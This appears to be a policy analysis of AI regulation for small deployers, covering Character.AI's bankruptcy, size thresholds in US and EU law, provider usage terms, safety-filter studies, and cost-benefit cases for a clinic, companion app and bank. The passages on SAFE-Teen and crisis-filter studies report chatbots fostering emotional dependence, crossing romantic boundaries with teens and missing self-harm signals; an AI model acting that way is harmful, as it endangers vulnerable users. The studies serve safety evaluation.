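Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Kentucky's attorney general, who is suing the company, said it had more than 20 million monthly users. Other state attorneys general count over 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

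Character.AI's workforce was small relative to its number of users. The company spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits from January to August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's account of the court filings. If each employee cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year, that spending would pay for roughly 100 to 150 people, or one for every 130,000 to 200,000 monthly users. Computing cost $56.1 million over the same period, nearly three times as much as staff.

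The company also earned little from each user. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put its annualised revenue in 2025 at about $30 million, or $1.50 per monthly user. In the earlier companion app example, employing night staff to review flagged chats cost about £3 a user. At that rate, the staff would have cost Character.AI more than its entire revenue.

A buyer has bid just over $32 million for the Character.ai platform, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International (2026). Both sales need a judge's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

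Together the bids come to about $52 million, for a company that investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. At the invented injury rate from the first companion app example, 1 in 100,000 users a year, 20 million users would suffer 200 serious injuries a year. Assuming each injury costs $1 million, the harm would total $200 million a year. The proceeds of the sale would cover about three months of that, and other creditors also have claims on the money.

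Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company blamed legal costs in part but described a business that was unsustainable even without them. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The bankruptcy therefore does not show that lawsuits destroyed the company. The company settled with the families who sued, but someone who sues now is in a worse position because American bankruptcy courts can often let a buyer take a business free of old claims.

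The Character.AI case shows how quickly a firm's ability to pay can disappear. A regulator who looked at the company in 2023 would have seen a billion-dollar business that could compensate anyone it harmed. But lawsuits often take years, and compensation depends on the money the firm has when they end. Promises to users may also weaken when a firm is sold. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI, arguing that the buyer should remain bound by the company's original privacy commitments. The company says that adults' chat histories will move to the buyer but accounts of users under 18 will not.

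### Full and partial exemptions

California's ADMT rules rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act and apply only to businesses which that law covers. A for-profit firm is outside it if it falls below all three of these thresholds:

- yearly revenue of about $26.6 million, a figure that rises with inflation
- buying, selling or sharing the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households
- earning half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data

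"Sharing" here means passing data to others for targeted advertising, not simply holding it. A lender with $20 million in revenue could therefore use software to reject 50,000 applicants a year without owing any of them a notice under the ADMT rules, as long as it didn't trade in their data. Discrimination and lending laws would still apply. The exemption spares such a lender the fixed cost of a risk assessment, but it also removes duties that cost little per applicant, such as the notice.

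Colorado's 2024 Act, which never took effect, would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees from having a risk-management programme, completing impact assessments and publishing a statement about their systems. They would still have owed reasonable care, notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and a chance to appeal. To qualify, a deployer would have had to avoid training the system on its own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied.

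This design moved much of the fixed-cost work to the developer, but the developer's assessment might not suit every deployer. For example, a credit model that works well nationally could be much less accurate for the seasonal workers who borrow from one small lender.

*Concerning artificial intelligence systems*, a bill to amend the 2024 Act, would have gone further by exempting any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in yearly revenue. Because meeting either test was enough, a firm with 200 employees would have been exempt regardless of its revenue or how many decisions it made.

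The law that replaced Colorado's 2024 Act has no exemption for small deployers, as Alston & Bird and the National Law Review both note. But it also drops the risk programme and impact assessments for everyone, so small firms have lost less than this suggests. The remaining duties are close to what a 40-person lender would have owed anyway. According to the Colorado General Assembly, until 2030 the attorney general must give firms of any size 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible. This probably helps small firms most, since they are more likely to break a rule they had not heard of.

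### Standards that scale

American data security law often covers small firms but requires less of them. The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health records, requires a clinic to consider four things when it chooses safeguards: its size, complexity and capabilities; its technical systems; the cost of the measures; and the probability and seriousness of the risks. A small clinic with very sensitive records therefore cannot justify weaker safeguards by its size alone.

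Some HIPAA measures are compulsory, while others are "addressable", which means a clinic may use an equivalent measure, or in some cases none, if it records why the standard one is unreasonable for it. Some organisations treated "addressable" as "optional", and in January 2025 the US health department proposed making nearly all the measures compulsory. If an AI law let small deployers skip human review by recording a reason, some could likewise treat the review as optional.

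New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 lists what larger firms must include in a reasonable security programme, such as staff training and checks on suppliers. A small business needs only safeguards appropriate to its size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. A business counts as small if it has fewer than 50 employees, or less than $3 million in revenue in each of the past three years, or less than $5 million in assets. Small firms therefore have a vaguer duty than larger ones, although a court would probably be more lenient with them.

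The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires non-bank lenders and other financial firms to have a security programme appropriate to their size, their activities and the sensitivity of their data. A firm that holds information on fewer than 5,000 consumers can omit four expensive items: a written risk assessment, regular penetration tests and vulnerability scans (or continuous monitoring instead), a written incident response plan, and a yearly report to its board. It must still encrypt data and control who can see it. This exemption comes close to the approach recommended in the CV scorer example, because it removes mainly fixed costs and applies only to firms that affect few people.

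### The EU's relief for small firms

The EU AI Act imposes almost the same duties on firms of every size but makes some of them easier for smaller firms to meet. This relief originally went to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main text of the Digital Omnibus, extended much of the relief to small mid-caps, which are larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and, according to Steptoe, either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet below a separate limit.

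Most of the relief that changes how a firm complies goes to providers:

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Does it reach deployers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quality management scaled to the firm's size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simplified elements of quality management | Yes, if they have no partner or linked firms | No | No |
| Priority access to an EU-level testing scheme | Yes | Yes | No, unless they are also developing a system |
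| Support for training staff about AI | Yes | Not singled out | Yes |
| Questionnaire for fundamental rights assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes, at any size |
| Penalties that take economic viability into account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices | Yes |

None of this reduces a deployer's duties under Article 26, which are the same for a shop with six employees as for a multinational. The questionnaire helps only deployers that must carry out a fundamental rights assessment, such as banks and public bodies. A small deployer that becomes a provider by changing a system's purpose can use the provider reliefs, but it takes on far more work.

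Even for providers, the relief is limited, because under the regulation they must "in any event" respect the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. ACT welcomed the extension to small mid-caps but pointed out that moving a deadline does not change the eventual cost of compliance.

Lower maximum fines are the most valuable concession to smaller deployers. A large firm that breaks its Article 26 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs and small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, and only SMEs get the lower of those figures.

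| Deployer | Maximum fine for breaking Article 26 | Maximum fine for a banned practice |
|---|---|---|
| SME with €10 million turnover | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Small mid-cap with €100 million turnover | €3 million | €35 million |
| Large firm with €1 billion turnover | €30 million | €70 million |

The extension was meant to help firms that outgrow the SME category. Previously, when a firm left that category at €50 million turnover, its maximum fine under Article 26 jumped from €1.5 million to €15 million. The jump now comes when a firm outgrows the small mid-cap category. At €150 million turnover, the maximum rises from €4.5 million to €15 million. For banned practices, the maximum still jumps when a firm leaves the SME category, from €3.5 million to €35 million.

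These caps prevent a careless mistake from bankrupting a small firm, but they weaken deterrence where it is already poor. If a firm with five employees and €2 million in turnover ran a companion app with two million users that unlawfully exploited children's vulnerability, its maximum fine would be €140,000, or 7 cents per user. An order to withdraw the app would matter much more than the fine.

### What firms do near a threshold

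Firms may stay small to keep an exemption. In France, many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that an unusual number of French firms had just under 50 employees. It estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and that the total loss was 3.4 percent of GDP. Most of that loss came from unemployment and depended on an assumption that wages could not fall far enough to absorb the cost, so the estimate should not be applied to thresholds in general.

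Some of the bunching may also come from firms under-reporting their staff. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared different records of the same firms and concluded that many had done this. Those firms avoided the duties without giving up any growth, which is better for the economy than staying small but worse for the workers the laws protect.

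Thresholds based on other measures cause similar behaviour. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, temporarily exempted firms from some requirements if their publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that firms near this threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which helped them stay below it.

An AI deployer can avoid a headcount threshold more easily than a French factory can. A factory that stops at 49 workers to stay below a threshold of 50 usually gives up some output, but a chatbot firm can rent more computing power and double its users, or use contractors for the work its fiftieth employee would have done. To stay below the threshold, it might even avoid hiring people to review dangerous conversations.

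Phasing duties in over a range of sizes reduces a firm's incentive to stop growing, as does delaying them after it crosses a threshold. Since 2020, many duties on French firms have applied only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. Five years would be far too long for a chatbot, which can gain millions of users in months, but a delay of a few months would let a growing firm hire reviewers before the duty begins.

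### Headcount, revenue or users

Headcount is easy to check against payroll records, and revenue against accounts. Revenue also gives some indication of whether a firm can afford a safeguard, though it understates the reach of a free app. Of the three measures, only the number of people affected appears in the formula for expected harm.

The choice matters a great deal for a companion app with five employees, $4 million in revenue and two million users:

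| Law | Measure of size | Does the app count as small? |
|---|---|---|
| California's ADMT rules | Revenue, or trade in personal data | Yes, unless it trades in enough data |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Staff | Yes |
| SHIELD Act | Staff, revenue or assets | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Staff, with turnover or assets | Yes |
| Audit delay in Adam's Law | Revenue | Yes |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Consumers on file | No |

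The table compares only the tests, because several of these laws would not cover a companion app at all. Character.AI was too big for Colorado's exemption, but it would probably have counted as an SME or small mid-cap in the EU. Its revenue in its best month was $5.3 million, or about $64 million annualized. Under Adam's Law, an operator of that size that admits children can wait until 2032 for its first safety audit, even if it has two million children's accounts, because it earns far less than the $500 million limit.

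Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, user numbers can override staff size and finances. The Act exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets from many platform duties. But a platform that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated "very large" and lose that exemption, however few people it employs. It must also assess its risks every year and pay for independent audits. These extra duties start four months after designation. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months.

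A threshold of 45 million users makes sense for risks to society as a whole, such as election disinformation, but it is much too high for companion apps. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users *worldwide*, less than half the threshold. At the injury rate used above, an app just below the threshold could have about 450 serious injuries a year.

User numbers also don't show who the users are or how long they use a service. One app might have a million adults who each use it for five minutes a month, while a second app has 50,000 teenagers who each use it for two hours a day. The second app has 36 times as many hours of conversation, and its users are more vulnerable. A legislator could set a lower threshold for services that admit children, or count hours of use instead of users. Firms already record how long people use their apps, because advertisers and investors ask for this data.

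## What safeguards cost and achieve, with three worked cases

A firm that rents a model can record how long users talk to it and end a session after an hour, but cannot retrain the model to flatter them less. A sensible duty therefore has to match what the deployer can change.

### Who controls what

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that responsibility should partly follow control. When a firm rents its model, control divides roughly as follows:

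| Safeguard | Company that trains and runs the model | Deployer that rents it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Decides which behaviour to reward | Can only choose another model |
| Filters | Can use signals from inside the model | Can add a separate filter that reads the messages |
| Instructions | Sets the default behaviour | Sets the persona, tone and forbidden topics |
| Audience | Can forbid some audiences by contract | Admits or excludes users |
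| Human review and escalation | Can require them by contract | Hires the reviewers and decides which cases they see |
| Monitoring | Sees many customers' traffic but little context | Knows its own users and may learn what happened to them |

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, a clinic that instructs a general assistant to sort patients by urgency changes the assistant's purpose and could take on a provider's duties, like the employer that built a CV-ranking service on such an assistant. A deployer could also take on these duties by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system or by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk afterwards.

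The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it normally has to help the new provider. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

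This exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its assistant used for triage. But it can leave a small clinic with a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to meet them. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on information and technical access, which may fill part of the gap. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, which could usefully explain how the two provisions interact.

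The threshold is higher for a firm that further trains a general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the firm becomes the provider of the modified *model* only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that its duties then cover only the modification. A firm that trains a model to sound warmer for a companion app would probably stay below that threshold, but it would still be the provider of the *system* it sells.

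### Conditions in the providers' contracts

Model companies also impose their own conditions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review medical triage advice before the patient receives it, and credit decisions before the bank carries them out. It also requires that the people affected know AI was involved. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid firms to automate high-stakes actions in medicine or credit without human review. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) rule out medical advice and any app that people under 18 are likely to use.

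| Terms | Triage chatbot | Companion app with teenage users | Automated credit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Review of each recommendation; disclosure | Extra safeguards for minors; disclosure | Review of each decision, including approvals; disclosure |
| OpenAI | "Appropriate" involvement of a licensed professional for advice that needs a licence | No sexual or violent roleplay with minors, among other bans | Human review |
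| Google (Gemini API) | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule in these terms |

For products that serve minors, Anthropic lists measures such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring. It audits customers periodically and may suspend those with persistently high violation rates. Direct use of Google's cloud platform falls under separate terms, so a firm might still get access to a Google model that way.

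These conditions are the same for a clinic with 12 staff as for a hospital chain, and they vary little with risk within a category. Anthropic exempts general health information, but once a chatbot interprets a patient's own symptoms, its answer about a sore throat needs the same review as one about chest pain.

### Filters, instructions and the choice of model

The main drawbacks of an output filter are extra computing and false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier filters added about 23 percent to computing and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic. The newer system screens every exchange with a check that needs little computing and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger filter, which cuts refusals to 0.05 percent. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites an Anthropic estimate that the overhead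 is now about 1 percent of computing on one of Anthropic's large models.

Deployers may not be able to get the same price. The newer system saves money partly by reusing calculations from inside the model, which a firm that rents the model usually cannot see. A separate filter may also add proportionally more to the cost of a small, cheap chatbot. Anthropic built these filters to block help with weapons, so their results do not show how well a filter would catch encouragement to self-harm.

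Instructions are much cheaper. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios that clinicians had written. In about half of the conversations, they added instructions that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage outside support and avoid emotional dependence. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 percent, but the improvement was uneven:

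| Type of failure | Without the instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instructions worked best against behaviour they explicitly discouraged, but they did not make the chatbots better at noticing hints. OpenAI has published ready-made teen-safety instructions for developers, which it describes as a starting point and not a guarantee, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

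The choice of model mattered even more. Without the instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With them, the worst model still failed 43.6 percent of the time, so a deployer could do better with a good model and no instructions than with a bad model and careful ones.

Mock and colleagues counted a failure if a chatbot went wrong in any version of a scenario, and no actual teenagers took part, so these rates are not the chance that a real teenager gets a bad answer. An AI judge scored the replies and matched the majority of clinicians 91 percent of the time. That agreement was mostly on whether a criterion applied at all, and agreement on the quality of replies was only moderate.

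### Finding users in crisis

A crisis filter checks users' messages for signs of danger. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by their employer, Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages. It caught 99.0 percent of crises and correctly passed 99.2 percent of other messages. OpenAI's general moderation filter caught only 42 percent of the same crises, so a deployer that relies on a general filter may miss most crises.

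If 2 percent of messages indicate a crisis, about 72 percent of the Verily filter's alerts are correct. If the rate is 0.15 percent, the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, about 16 percent would be correct. On a second set of messages, written by people, the filter let through 85.9 percent of the harmless ones. With that accuracy and a crisis rate of 0.15 percent, 1 alert in 100 would be correct.

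The simulated crises were also fairly easy to detect, since 91 percent stated the danger directly. Real users may be less direct. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one who referred to self-harm with a private code of shapes and colours.

One study audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. An AI judge flagged 800 conversations, of which Ash's separate safety filter had already caught 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of those, which left three misses. The clinicians therefore read about 115 conversations for each miss.

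Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered help in all six. This is encouraging, but with only six cases, the true share of at-risk conversations in which Ash fails to offer help could be as high as 46 percent.

Recognising a crisis helps only if the chatbot acts on it. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), companion apps scored 5.4 percent for crisis referral, compared with 82.9 percent for general-purpose models. Grok 4.3 recognised 85 percent of crises but produced five or more harmful responses in most trials. A deployer can close part of this gap by having its filter display a hotline whatever the model writes.

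None of these studies measured whether a referral prevents injuries. That would require following users after the conversation, which no published chatbot trial seems to have done.

### Age checks, breaks and parental controls

Software that estimates age from a face is least reliable near the legal age limit. NIST reported in 2024 that the best average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in 2014. If errors of that size follow a bell curve around the true age, the software would classify about 35 percent of people aged sixteen and a half as adults.

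A firm can add a margin by accepting only people who look at least 25. That would let through 1.4 percent of those sixteen-and-a-half-year-olds, but about 88 percent of people aged twenty and a half would have to prove their age another way. The burden of a good age check therefore falls largely on young adults.

There appear to be no published trials of break reminders in companion chatbots. Reminders cost almost nothing, which is a good reason to include them but doesn't justify counting them as a substitute for a better safeguard.

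Parental controls that are off by default can help only the children whose parents turn them on. In January 2024, Snapchat's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of the app's 20 million American teenage users, or 2 percent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. California's new law avoids this problem by keeping its limits on until a parent changes them.

### Reviewers who defer to the software

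Human review is a much weaker safeguard if reviewers trust the software too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

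The experiment's results make it unsafe to assume that a qualified reviewer catches nearly every error. However, the experiment deliberately included wrong suggestions, and nurses and loan officers may behave differently from its participants.

### A clinic with 12 staff

Suppose the clinic's chatbot handles 20,000 triage conversations a year. As in the earlier clinic example, 1 conversation in 1,000 describes something urgent, the chatbot wrongly reassures 5 percent of those patients, a tenth of those wrongly reassured come to serious harm, and each injury costs £500,000. That makes 20 urgent cases and one wrong reassurance a year, with an expected annual harm of £50,000.

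The clinic could have a nurse check any conversation that mentions a danger sign, such as chest pain, before the patient receives advice. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations mention one, and these contain 70 percent of the wrong reassurances. At three minutes each and £30 an hour, the nurse's time costs £1,500. Maintaining and testing the list of danger signs costs another £5,000. Checking all 20,000 would cost £30,000 in nurse time.

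The weakest assumption is the share of errors that the nurse notices. The table uses 80 percent as an optimistic figure and borrows the other two from the radiologists:

| Nurse checks | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if she notices 80% | If 46% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a danger sign | £6,500 | £28,000 | £16,100 | £7,000 |
| Every conversation | £30,000 | £40,000 | £23,000 | £10,000 |

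The targeted check is worth its cost in every column. Extending it to all conversations costs £23,500 more and prevents at most another £12,000 of harm. Even the £12,000 estimate is optimistic, because a nurse who reads 20,000 conversations to find one dangerous mistake will struggle to stay alert.

With only 20 urgent cases a year, the clinic also cannot tell from its own records whether the chatbot's error rate is 5 percent or 1 percent. That difference matters because the targeted check breaks even at an error rate of just under 1.2 percent if the nurse notices 80 percent of errors. The clinic should therefore ask the vendor for test results or run its own practice cases.

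Anthropic's policy requires more than this calculation supports, because a qualified person would have to review every triage recommendation. OpenAI's policy requires "appropriate" professional involvement, which might allow the targeted check. The EU AI Act would require competent human oversight if the chatbot counted as high-risk, but it does not specify what share of conversations a nurse must read. The British ALARP standard could require the full check, since its extra cost is only about twice the extra benefit if the nurse is attentive.

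### A companion app with 40 staff

This app has five million users, of whom 500,000 are under 18. It would contribute to 50 serious injuries a year, a harm valued at £50 million, if the injury rate and value were the same as in the first companion app example. If automatic crisis referral prevents 40 percent of the harm, as in that example, it would prevent £20 million of harm a year.

If the app spent as much on computing per user as Character.AI did in 2026, its computing bill would be about £16 million a year. A separate filter that added 23 percent to that bill would cost £3.7 million, and clinicians to write and test the referral might cost £300,000, for a total of about £4 million. If the model's provider could run the filter for 1 percent of the computing bill, the total would be £460,000.

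The 40 percent is a guess, and the weakest assumption, because nobody has measured how many injuries referral prevents. But the expensive version breaks even at 8 percent and the cheap one at about 1 percent, so crisis referral would still be worth its cost if the guess were far too high.

Human reviewers are a closer call. Suppose they would prevent another £10 million of harm, 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and the filter assesses each user once a week. Each alert takes five minutes to read, at £25 an hour:

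| Filter | Alerts a week | Full-time reviewers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as on Verily's simulated messages | 47,000 | 113 | £5.1 million |
| As accurate as on messages people wrote | 711,000 | 1,700 | £77 million |
| The same, plus a second filter that removes nine in ten false alarms | 78,000 | 185 | £8.4 million |

The false alarm rate is the only difference between the top row, where the safeguard is good value, and the middle row, where it is ruinously expensive. The firm should measure that rate on its own traffic before it hires anyone. Even in the best case, it would need nearly three times its present workforce.

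The expensive filter would also be hard to afford. At Character.AI's 2025 revenue of $1.50 per user, the app would earn about £6 million a year, and the filter alone would take two-thirds of that. Switching to a cheaper model that fails more often could cancel the benefit.

American chatbot laws generally require the referral but do not specify a number of reviewers. California also sets a two-hour daily limit for children, which this calculation cannot support because nobody has shown how much harm the limit prevents. It may still work, and should be studied. Adults get a crisis protocol but few of the other protections, even though they suffer 45 of the app's 50 injuries if the injury rate is the same at every age.

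### A large bank

Suppose a European bank's software decides 500,000 loan applications a year and rejects 200,000. If 5 percent of those rejections are wrong, the bank turns away 10,000 people who would have repaid. If each loses €600 through delay or a more expensive loan elsewhere, the total harm is €6 million a year.

The bank could have staff review rejections at €10 each. Reviewers will sometimes approve loans to people who cannot repay. Suppose each such loan does €1,000 of combined harm to the borrower and the bank. An attentive reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong rejections and overturns 0.5 percent of the sound ones, while a deferential reviewer corrects 10 percent and overturns 0.1 percent. The 40,000 applications closest to the cut-off contain 6,000 of the wrong rejections.

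| Staff reconsider | Yearly cost | Net harm prevented, attentive | Net harm prevented, deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 rejections | €2.0 million | €1.45 million | €0.41 million |
| The 40,000 closest to the cut-off | €0.4 million | €1.27 million | €0.33 million |

Reconsidering every rejection is not worth the cost, even if the reviewers are attentive. Reconsidering only the close cases is worth three times its cost with attentive reviewers and slightly less than its cost with deferential ones. The bank can find out whether its reviewers are attentive or deferential by mixing in applications whose correct answer it already knows. It could also hide the software's score until the reviewer has formed a view.

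Unlike the clinic, a bank this large also has enough applicants to detect groups that the software consistently misjudges. Correcting the model once can then prevent thousands of errors without anyone rereading a file.

Legal requirements do not closely match these calculations. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of credit scoring but does not set a share of decisions that staff must reconsider. The GDPR generally lets people rejected by software alone ask for a human to intervene, which helps those who complain but not those who assume the software was right. If the errors amount to direct racial discrimination, the bank must stop them whatever the correction costs.

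The law may also require less than the harm would justify. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the draft treats mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. Software that handles only premium cards or leisure loans might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if a wrongful rejection costs the applicant the same €600.

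Anthropic's policy would be the most expensive for the bank. It waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals. If Claude made the decisions, staff would have to review all 500,000, at a cost of €5 million. The policy does not apply to a statistical scoring model that the bank built itself, even if that model makes more mistakes. The bank could probably also use Claude to extract figures from payslips and let a fixed formula decide, because the policy exempts fixed rules under which the model makes no judgement about the applicant.
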